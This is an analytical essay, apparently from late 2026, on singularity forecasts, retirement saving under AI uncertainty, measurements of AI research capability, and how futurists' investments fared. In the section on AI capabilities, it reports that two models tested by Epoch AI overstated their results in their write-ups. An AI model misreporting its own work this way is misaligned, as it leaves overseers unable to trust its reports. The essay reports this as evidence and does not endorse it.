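This is a good answer to Rudolf if a reader mainly wants to be comfortable, since a person can have enough toilets. It is less convincing for the goods on Todd's list, because people might never feel that they have had enough healthy years, and there will still be only one best beach.

Musk gave his own economic explanation in June, when he told Diamandis that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future." According to Rogelberg, Musk expects the output of goods and services to outgrow the money supply, so that prices fall. But falling prices help savers. If prices drop by 90%, savings of $100,000 buy what $1 million used to buy. The claim that money will become irrelevant is much stronger than the claim that prices will fall, because money is irrelevant only when everything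 its owner wants is free, including land and other people's attention.

Musk also made his advice conditional. HousingWire quotes him as saying that retirement saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true." That condition is too easy to meet, because his conclusion also requires someone to distribute the income from AI. AI could surpass all human intelligence by 2030, as he predicts, while its owners keep the proceeds and everyone else needs their savings even more.

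His fortune passed $1.1 trillion in June, when SpaceX sold shares to the public. He told Diamandis that the figure just represented a percentage of the companies he had built. His wealth is therefore in company ownership, the kind of asset that Rudolf, Todd and Trammell expect to become more valuable. He may still be sincere, since he has reasons to control his companies whatever money is worth. But if he is wrong, a reader who followed his advice might run short of money, a risk he doesn't face himself.

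Many Americans had little saving to give up. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of adults said they had set aside three months of expenses for emergencies, down from 59% in 2021. Fewer than half could cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings.

### Mitchell and Schrager reply

Olivia Mitchell, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, called Musk's advice risky and potentially damaging. In the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026), she argues that people still have to plan and save because optimistic scenarios may not happen. Her argument requires only that Musk's forecast be uncertain.

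In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Schrager (2026) considered several possibilities for AI. One was that it might resemble railways, the telegraph and electricity, which transformed life while growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would then rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save, and old people would still have to pay for human help.

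Alternatively, AI might speed up innovation itself and cure cancer. People would then live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. Someone who needs $20,000 a year from savings would need $600,000 for a 30-year retirement instead of $400,000 for a 20-year one, before counting investment returns. Schrager also thought a life with only robot companions sounded grim and expected human carers' pay to rise.

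In a worse case, AI disappoints, the data centres never pay for themselves, and the market falls and takes years to recover. People would need savings then. The opposing advice also carries a risk here, because someone who had put all her money into AI shares could lose much of it just as governments collected less tax and had to reconsider how much they could afford to pay pensioners. Schrager herself owned an index fund.

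She agreed there would be no need to save if AI killed everyone, but she considered this far less likely and no basis for a retirement plan. She was also sure Musk didn't have this in mind.

Her column is a strong reply to anyone who is merely optimistic about AI. It doesn't quite answer Musk, because even in her most dramatic good scenario people still work for wages and charge for care. It also doesn't discuss the outcome that worried Rudolf, in which AI succeeds and wages collapse, though that would have strengthened her case for saving.

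### Saving a fraction of the usual amount

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and money, have debated a compromise on their forum. The proposed rule is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, and to save that percentage of what you otherwise would. Someone who normally saves $10,000 a year and sees a 60% chance of transformative AI before retirement would save $4,000. The author suggested giving much of the rest to good causes while it could still make a difference, and recommended saving more if your job was likely to disappear soon.

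Some readers disagreed with the premise. One planned to buy shares in AI companies in case machines took their work, and thought the shares could return a thousandfold. Another questioned whether anyone should sacrifice much for a distant future self. If a person is only a chain of connected mental states, the 75-year-old who spends the pension is in some ways a different person from the 30-year-old who pays for it. That is a reason to save less whether or not AI arrives, though most people would be sorry to see even a stranger in poverty if they could have prevented it cheaply.

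The rule is easy to use, but it assumes that transformative AI would always make savings useless. If wages vanish and property survives, savings become more valuable.

### A model of the decision

Suppose that a woman has 100 to spend now and expects an income of 50 later. Her savings earn no interest. Her satisfaction is logarithmic, so going from 50 to 100 does her as much good as going from 100 to 200. If *p* is the chance that savings will matter and *y* is her later income, she chooses the amount *s* that maximises

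ln(100 − s) + p ln(y + s).

One more unit of saving costs her 1/(100 − s) now and brings an expected p/(y + s) later. At the best choice the two are equal, which gives

s = (100p − y)/(1 + p),

or zero if that comes out negative.

| | Savings certain to matter | 50% chance that savings matter |
|---|---|---|
| She expects 50 later | Saves 25 | Saves 0 |
| Her later income will vanish | Saves 50 | Saves 33 |

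When there is a 50% chance that savings won't matter, she stops saving altogether in the first row but saves only a third less in the second. In the first row she can rely on having 50 anyway, so she has little reason to spend less now for an uncertain benefit. In the second she has nothing else to live on, so she saves more than the original 25 despite a 50% chance that the money will be wasted.

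Usually she won't know which row applies to her. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that savings won't matter, a 25% chance of ordinary life, and a 25% chance that her wages vanish while savings keep their value. Her best choice is to save exactly 25, the same amount she would save if she had never heard of the singularity. The two effects cancel whenever a wage collapse is half as likely as savings not mattering. She should save more if a wage collapse is likelier than that, and less if it is less likely.

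Todd gives a wage collapse enough weight to recommend saving more, while Musk gives it almost none. Schrager gives most weight to ordinary life, so she recommends roughly ordinary saving. All three could use the same model and still disagree. Even a woman who is 80% sure that savings won't matter should save about 10 if she splits the other 20% equally between ordinary life and a wage collapse.

Government support considerably weakens her reason to save more. If the state would pay her 25 after her wages vanished, she would save more than 25 only if a wage collapse were twice as likely as a future in which savings don't matter. Without the payment, the collapse would only have to be half as likely.

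High returns raise her saving less than Todd's hundredfold figure suggests. With a 50% chance that savings matter and an income of 50 later, a hundredfold return raises her saving from 0 to 33. No return could raise it further, because she would be so rich in the good case that more money would help her little. She would save more only if she badly wanted something expensive, such as extra years of life.

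The next table gives her spending under each outcome, on the assumption that the state pays her 10 if her wages vanish.

| Amount saved | Savings turn out not to matter | Ordinary life | Wages vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 now | 100 now, 50 later | 100 now, 10 later |
| 25 | 75 now | 75 now, 75 later | 75 now, 35 later |
| 50 | 50 now | 50 now, 100 later | 50 now, 60 later |

Saving 25 cuts what she can spend today by a quarter. If her wages vanish, it raises her later spending from 10 to 35, and that benefit is more than four times as large as the harm from spending less today. She should therefore save 25 rather than nothing if she thinks there is at least a 23% chance that her wages will vanish, even if the savings would be useless otherwise. If savings helped only in ordinary life, the chance of ordinary life would have to be at least 71% to justify saving 25, because she would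 have 50 to live on anyway.

Failing to save and later needing the money is worse than saving unnecessarily, and the difference is greatest for people who would otherwise have almost nothing. Someone with a paid-off house and a secure pension can follow Musk's advice with little danger, but also gains little from following Todd's.

In the model, she decides once, but in real life she can reconsider every year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in 2023 that worried readers should choose plans that would also work if the world stayed normal, and should keep up most of the retirement saving they would otherwise do. She can still spend her savings if the evidence changes, but she can't get back what she has already spent. An American who empties a retirement account early usually pays a 10% penalty as well as income tax.

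## How the dated forecasts stand in December 2026

A forecaster's past accuracy is one guide to how far to trust their current forecasts. Kurzweil has left the most to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described everyday life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. He rated his 2009 predictions 86% accurate, while volunteers rated them 42% or less.

### Kurzweil's marks

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Together, these two groups make up 86% of the total. He rated 17 partly correct and three wrong.

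He graded his own predictions generously. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, citing evidence that included music players worn as pins and a brand of jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and added that chips with several cores would soon raise the number.

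Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out his failed predictions. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored nearly all the rest. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this problem by asking volunteers to work through all the predictions in random order.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgments, of which 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were "cannot decide". In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, 30% of judgments were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

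Armstrong set out the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. His volunteers allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and gave full marks for trivial predictions, but did not give him the benefit of the doubt when the wording was vague. He also told them to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have used it to do better than someone who didn't. That is a good test for anyone who wants to invest based on a forecast.

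Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgments, with no extra years allowed. They rated about 24% of the statements true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all rated false and most about virtual reality. The highest-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have done much worse, but he had no such predictions to compare.

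### Why the scores differ

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are worded so loosely that people can disagree about whether they came true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling a conference in 2005, "By 2010 computers will disappear." He meant that they would become small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. A reader could call the prediction false because people still used laptops in 2010, while Kurzweil could point to the many embedded chips that people didn't notice.

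Forecasters also tend to grade their own predictions generously. Another futurist, in *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, scored a set of 1990s forecasts about 2025 and found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, a total very close to Kurzweil's. The New Atlantis reports that an outside judge, Alex Knapp of Forbes, found most of Kurzweil's 2009 predictions wrong.

The magazine's favourite prediction was that computing would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry. The American economy shrank in 2009. Consumer prices fell slightly that year, but because of the recession and cheaper oil rather than computing. On a lenient reading, half of the prediction was right, but anyone who had relied on its reasoning would have expected a boom.

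The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true, for a score of one out of two. A judge who treated them as a single prediction would have given zero out of one. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, thought Kurzweil deserved only 10 to 20%.

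A high accuracy rate may also just reflect easy predictions. In *futurist predictions*, Luu credits the economist Bryan Caplan with 100% accuracy, achieved mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions. That record is a good reason to listen when Caplan says something won't happen, but it doesn't help anyone estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

The hardest disagreement is over predictions that come true late. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a foundation of the winner's choice. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but thinks his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries.

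That is fair when judging who understood where technology was heading, but it is less help to someone who has saved just enough to live on until 2029 and has to get through four more years.

Some readers of Armstrong's results wondered whether Kurzweil's predictions simply come true later than he says. If he is always ten years too early, his 2029 date becomes 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date becomes 2059. Predictions for only two decades have been scored, which is too few to choose between these patterns, though recent progress in AI fits the slower one poorly.

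### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at a much wider group of forecasters. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range and rounding down.

This rule makes forecasts easy to compare, but it can count a forecast as wrong before its range has ended. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, which passed nine years ago.

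The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, so most of the experts had to be badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala thought this unsurprising, because people learn good judgment from quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also noted that a surprising number of forecasters used no model. They cited Good's 1962 guess as a date based on feeling, and Armstrong added one of his own.

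They tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions fit it poorly. Of the 55 where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The predictions fit better with the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since a third of the expert dates (21 of 62) were 16 to 25 years ahead. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 was 16 years ahead.

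Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Thirteen of the non-experts' 33 dates fell in the same range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. We therefore can't use the study to judge whether experts know more than other people about when AI will arrive. The experts' disagreement is still a good reason to distrust any one expert's forecast.

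### What AI can do now

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. For the best models in March 2025, it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check.

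The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the human completion times. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

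Mathematics has changed even more visibly. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis to show how hard it is to predict when somebody will have a new idea. They wrote that mathematicians rarely even guess when such problems will be solved.

In October, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Scott Aaronson, who had guessed in 2008 that human-level AI was many centuries away, called his post on the results *The Mathocalypse*. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. A specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years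 said the proof used a completely new construction.

AI models are much weaker when nobody can quickly check the answer. METR asked some models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

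Inventing better ways to train AI is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, trying to match a recent human-devised training method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

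Ordinary office work is difficult for AI models too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

AI companies have started to measure how much research their agents can do themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI still considers people central to the research.

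Ramez Naam, who recommended technology shares to the Extropians in 1997, thinks such figures discredit the famous graphs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI can do real work with 80% success only on tasks that take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is a thirty-third of what forecasters infer from benchmarks. If it grew as fast as METR's horizon, it would increase 33-fold in about a year and a half. Naam replies that it grew much more slowly between June and October, so the gap between real work and benchmarks is widening.

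METR's study of Anthropic is harder to weigh. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion), Rodriguez explains that the company's test scores began rising about twice as steeply around October 2025, and that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

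METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

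### The dates

The table covers the forecasts with the clearest dates made before 2012. Most later forecasts give dates that have not yet arrived.

| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines intelligent enough to design better ones | 1978 | Passed and wrong |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Passed and wrong |
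| Solomonoff | 1985 | Artificial researchers multiply until his equations reach infinity | 2036 | Still open |
| Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer as powerful as a brain | About 2010 | Right, by his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec | 1988 | A personal computer as powerful as a brain | About 2030 | Right and early, by the same estimate, if graphics chips count |
| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | March 2023 | Disputed by definition |
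| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence arrives, with surprise if it comes earlier or later | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1990s | A singularity begins, judging by computing speeds | 2021 | Passed and wrong |
| Moravec | 1999 | Robots first rival human intelligence | 2050 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A year's new machines have a billion times the power of all human intelligence | 2045 | Still open |
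| Hanson | 2008 | The world economy starts doubling within weeks | By about 2075 | Still open |

Every forecast of an actual thinking machine by a date now past was wrong, as was von Foerster's forecast that population would become infinite in November. The ones that have come true are Moravec's forecasts about hardware.

Whether Vinge's March 2023 deadline was met depends on what he meant by "means". Nobody in 2023 could have built a machine superior to people at everything, and nobody has built one since. But OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and developers already had the basic methods behind the models that now prove famous theorems, so someone could argue that they only needed more chips and practice. Vinge also expected the human era to end shortly after people had the means. If they had them in March 2023, the human era has lasted more than three and a half years since then.

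Vinge's other range has four years left. He meant a mind greater than ours in general, and the models that failed Epoch's employee standard don't meet that description. A machine that proves theorems nobody else could prove wouldn't meet it on that basis alone, because it could be superhuman just at mathematics, as Deep Blue was at chess.

Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021 appears in only one version of his essay. His overall guess matched Vinge's, so it may still prove right.

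Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 will be easier to score than most, because he and Kapor negotiated detailed rules for their bet on it. On current evidence, he could win the bet and still miss his harder target for that year, an AI that can do everything people can.

He deserves some credit for keeping to the date until much of the field came to accept a similar one. But with 95 forecasts spread across a century, a few were bound to fall near the right year, whatever it turns out to be.

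### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge also expected people to see automation replace "higher and higher level jobs" on the way to a singularity. Automation has moved up from clerical work to programming and mathematics, but so far it has mostly taken over tasks rather than whole jobs. OpenAI's researchers hand work to agents all day, at a median cost of $2,400 each at list prices, but OpenAI still employs the researchers. The persistent mass unemployment that Vinge expected to follow has not appeared.

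His best prediction, made in 1998, was that programmers would turn to biological methods and that ten or fifteen years later people might describe the resulting systems as animals. Neural networks began to improve greatly at about that time. Developers train them on examples instead of specifying what they should do in each case, and METR studies a model's abilities much as a zoologist would study an animal's, by setting it problems and watching what it does.

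Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explained it to general readers by the end of the month. This does not show that he was right, because magazines have always covered news within weeks and he was thinking of how the culture absorbs radical ideas. He offered no way to measure that, or to test his prediction that other artists would find the future as hard to imagine as science fiction writers did.

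Vinge thought the final step might surprise even the researchers who took it. It hasn't happened, so nobody can judge his forecast yet, but the idea seems less far-fetched now that Anthropic's staff can't say how much AI is speeding up their work.

He had also listed warning signs of failure. One was that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers got round this by running many processors at once, which suits neural networks very well. Another sign was that powerful computers would never become aware. Machines have learned to prove theorems, but there is no agreed test for awareness and the question remains unsettled.

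By 1998 he was most worried that software would improve ever more slowly, an idea he expressed in his mock "Murphy's Counterpoint". Instead, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has kept doubling every few months. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, but this trend is the opposite of what he feared.

### Were they right for the right reasons?

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", meaning work that people already know how to do, from insight. Engineers can often estimate how long grind will take, with Moore's law as the best example, but nobody can say when a new idea will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala objected to forecasters who extended a hardware trend until it matched the brain and predicted AI for that year. This inference is valid only if AI needs no new insights, and few forecasters had tried to show that.

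Moravec's record supports them. The hardware arrived on time or early, but the 2004 machines that matched his estimate of the brain's computing power could not think. Researchers still had to learn how to train large neural networks and what to train them on.

Moravec's calculation also left out the time a mind needs to learn. A computer as powerful as a brain would need thirty years to learn what a thirty-year-old has learned, if it learned in the same way. To finish in three months, it would have to be 120 times as powerful. At his rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, that increase takes another 14 years, which moves his supercomputer date from about 2010 to about 2024. The new date looks close to what happened, but some of that must be luck, since nobody knows the brain's real computing power and AI models read far more than any person could.

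Hardware mattered a great deal, mainly because it let researchers train models on a scale that had been impossible before. Many sceptics ignored the price of computing and so missed the main reason neural networks started to work.

Kurzweil was right to favor neural networks, but he expected researchers to improve them by scanning brains, and they did not. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed a similar pattern in Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Manufacturers still made computers with silicon instead of the carbon nanotubes he had expected, but his predictions about speech recognition and translation had largely come true, some only just in time.

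Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence without committing to one. Building a machine mind has been the fastest, although he thought amplifying human minds would probably be much easier. Biologists have contributed almost nothing. People working with computers have achieved more, but the computers do a growing share of the work.

Good came closest to describing the process. He imagined teaching a machine how it was made and asking it to design a better one, and developers now do roughly that, almost half a century after the date he gave.

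### Did the consequences follow?

AI has become better than people at some things long before others. It can prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but it can still fail to design a test that METR's staff would use. The forecasters mostly treated intelligence as a single quantity that would pass the human level once, and in Good's account the intelligence explosion starts with a machine better than people at everything.

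Uneven progress makes the start of an explosion harder to recognise. A company whose research runs twice as fast because of AI will do ten years' work in five, which is dramatic, but the speed-up need not keep growing. By Yudkowsky's criterion, an explosion requires each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement of similar size. One very uncertain estimate for one company can't show whether that is happening. METR would have to find the speed-up rising over several such studies, and outsiders would need to see more of the evidence.

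Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine adds that even most people who worry about such disasters expect them to be a few years away.

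The wider changes that the forecasters predicted have not arrived. Economic growth is far below the rate Kurzweil expected by now. Vinge expected that developments once thought to be a million years away would come within a century, and the clearest example so far is a few months of results in mathematics.

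## What happened to people's money, and to wages

People who bought American shares in the 1990s because they expected a singularity have mostly done well if they kept them, as have people who bought the same shares without having heard of the idea. Their returns depended heavily on which companies they picked and what they paid.

### The eight companies on Naam's list

Ramez Naam posted his list of eight technology companies on 13 October 1997. The table shows what $10,000 invested that day became, excluding dividends. The last row is a rough estimate for an investor who put equal amounts into all eight and kept whatever shares or cash she received in takeovers.

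| | March 2000 peak | October 2002 low | Latest | Latest, in 1997 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | $15,800 | $8,000 | $75,000 | $36,000 |
| Nasdaq | $29,000 | $6,400 | $139,000 | $67,000 |
| Naam's list | about $40,000 | about $9,000 | about $90,000 | about $45,000 |

The latest index figures use closing prices for 4 December 2026 from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026), and the latest figure for the list is for the end of 2025. An S&P 500 investor who reinvested dividends over this long period would have around $120,000 instead of $75,000.

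Naam told the other Extropians that growth shares, held for five years, were a "low risk investment" returning about 40% a year. At the end of his five years, four days after the Nasdaq's low, the shares on his list were worth a little less than they had cost. But investors who followed his advice to hang on tight eventually profited.

The list's gains above inflation came from Microsoft and Oracle. Each rose about thirtyfold by the end of 2025, and together they account for more than four-fifths of the list's value. The other six companies together roughly doubled, which only kept up with consumer prices.

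AOL bought Netscape in 1999 with its own shares, which lost most of their value after AOL merged with Time Warner. Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002 with shares worth about 70% less than Compaq's October 1997 price. Shares in Sun, whose computers ran much of the early internet, were worth about eight times their 1997 price in March 2000, but Oracle bought the company in 2010 for less than half the 1997 price. Dell's founder and a private equity firm bought out the other shareholders in 2013 at close to the 1997 price. Dell returned to the stock market five years later and went on to sell many AI servers, but the earlier shareholders had already been bought out. Intel is still independent, and its shares had risen by only about 60% in the 28 years to the end of 2025.

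All eight companies were leaders in an industry that grew enormously, so Naam was right about the technology. The best part of his plan was probably that he spread his money widely enough to include two big winners.

Yudkowsky had objected that Microsoft's stock cost 60 times the company's annual earnings. Investors who avoided the stock in 1997 because of this missed a thirtyfold gain, but those who ignored him and bought at the end of 1999 waited almost 17 years to break even.

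We remember Naam's list partly because it includes Microsoft. The next day another Extropian, James Rogers, recommended TriQuint Semiconductor and a database company called Informix, which he considered speculative "but fairly sound". He thought investors were too worried about Informix's management. The following month Informix admitted it had overstated its revenue for several years, and IBM bought its database business in 2001.

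### The price mattered more than the technology

The S&P 500 took over seven years to regain its March 2000 high, according to S&P Global, and the Nasdaq took fifteen. By 4 December 2026, both indexes stood at about 4.8 times those peaks, or roughly 2.5 times after inflation. The Nasdaq was ahead at the end of May, when ETF Trends put its gain after inflation at 172%, compared with 153% for the S&P 500, but it lost that lead as AI shares fell. Smartphones, cloud computing and machines that prove theorems all arrived after the 2000 peaks, but people who bought the technology-heavy Nasdaq at its peak still did slightly worse than people who bought the S&P 500 at its peak, because the S&P 500 pays higher dividends.

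Robin Hanson sold his American shares in October 1999 because he thought they were too expensive. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills* gives yearly returns with dividends and interest included. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2002, the S&P 500 lost 37% and 10-year US government bonds gained 42%. Bonds were still slightly ahead at the end of 2018, when $100 invested at the end of 1999 had become $251 in bonds and $244 in shares. Shares have since returned far more than bonds, so whether Hanson's sale looks like a good decision depends on the year you check.

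In 1994 he advised people to own mutual funds as insurance against falling wages. An investor who put $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund at the end of that year would now have about $275,000 with dividends reinvested, or about $120,000 in 1994 money. Nobody has made an upload, so the investor has not needed the insurance.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that share prices would triple if investors understood how fast growth was speeding up. Over the ten years from the end of 2000, $100 in the S&P 500 became $115 with dividends, which was less than inflation. Kurzweil could reply that investors hadn't understood yet, so this doesn't directly refute him. But a saver who bought shares because of his essay would have ended the decade poorer, even though computing improved about as fast as he had predicted.

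Shares worldwide have returned 3.5% a year after inflation since 2000, compared with 5.2% over the past 125 years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2025). Over 25 years, $10,000 would grow to about $23,600 at the first rate and about $35,500 at the second. Shareholders therefore earned below-average returns during a period of remarkable progress in information technology. UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026), by the same researchers, adds that new technologies don't always cause bubbles and that bubbles don't always lead to poor returns in the long run. People who bought the Nasdaq in 1997, for example, did well in the long run despite the bubble.

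All these figures come from a single run of history, and they assume an investor who never had to withdraw money. *Stocks for the Long Run Revisited* (2026), from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, points out that few people can plan even 40 years ahead before "something comes up" and they have to withdraw some of it. For programmers in 2002, the reason was often that they had lost their jobs in the same slump that cut the value of their shares.

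### Cowen's gold and government bonds

Tyler Cowen's $10 million portfolio for a world of extreme surprises had $1.5 million in gold and the rest in currencies and government securities, according to Econlib. If an investor had bought it in October 2009 and split the remaining $8.5 million equally between 10-year US government bonds and three-month Treasury bills, the gold would have been worth about $6.2 million by the end of 2025 and the rest about $11.3 million. The total of $17.5 million is a little under $12 million in 2009 money.

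An S&P 500 fund would have turned the $10 million into about $85 million.

Most foreign currencies fell against the dollar over those years, so holding them would not have helped. Bonds were the main weakness. According to NYU Stern, 10-year government bonds returned 37% in total between the end of 2009 and the end of 2018, while shares returned 169%.

Gold did much better, particularly in 2025, when it rose 64% while the S&P 500 returned 18%, according to Morningstar (2026). That year brought several of the surprises Cowen might have had in mind. *Data Update 3 for 2026* (2026) lists large American tariffs, a downgrade of the government's credit rating, the longest government shutdown so far and challenges to the independence of the Federal Reserve.

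The comparison is hard on Cowen for two reasons. Shares had crashed in the financial crisis and were still cheap in October 2009, so the starting date favours the index fund. He was also answering a question about safety, and his mix kept its value after inflation, as a safe portfolio should. A person who already has $10 million may reasonably care more about keeping it than about turning it into $85 million. But a household with $30,000 in savings and 35 years until retirement would have given up most of its pension by holding this portfolio.

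### Thiel's fund and Kurzweil's fund

Peter Thiel's essay on investing in the face of catastrophe came out in 2008, just before his hedge fund, Clarium Capital, collapsed. Clarium gained more than 50% in the first half of that year. Gawker's *The Peter Thiel Bubble* reports that its main fund then lost 39% between July and December, leaving it down 4.5% for the year. It lost money in 2009 and fell about another 23% in 2010, while the S&P 500 returned 45% over those two years. By then, according to a Bloomberg report in *B'berg* (Spear's, 2011), clients who had stayed since the mid-2008 peak had lost 65%, and the fund's assets had shrunk by about 90%.

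Thiel had correctly predicted the fall in American house prices. The financial journalist Felix Salmon, quoted in *Thiel update* (2011), thought his calls were right but that volatility and weak risk management had ruined his fund, Clarium, anyway. I think Salmon is too lenient on one point. Thiel had argued that only futures without a catastrophe are worth investing for, but Clarium stayed pessimistic about the American economy while the market recovered.

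He made his fortune from early stakes in PayPal and Facebook, which most people could not have bought.

Much less is known about FatKat, Kurzweil's fund. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, reported that Kurzweil had founded the company in 1999 but that the fund had been trading for only about a year. A supercomputer processed market data, and he hoped AI would eventually run a fund entirely by itself. He wouldn't disclose the returns, citing securities rules. One of his backers, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, called himself "a very happy investor". No later results seem to be public, so FatKat can't count as evidence for or against Kurzweil's forecasts.

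Earlier in his career, Kurzweil was right that computers would learn to read print, imitate a piano and understand speech, and he founded a company for each. Xerox bought the reading-machine company for $6.25 million in 1980. The music company was bankrupt when a Korean piano maker bought it for $12 million. The speech company went public in 1993, had an accounting scandal in which Kurzweil was not implicated, and was sold for $53 million in 1997. Speech recognition is now standard on smartphones, but other companies made most of the money from it.

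### Nvidia and the closed companies

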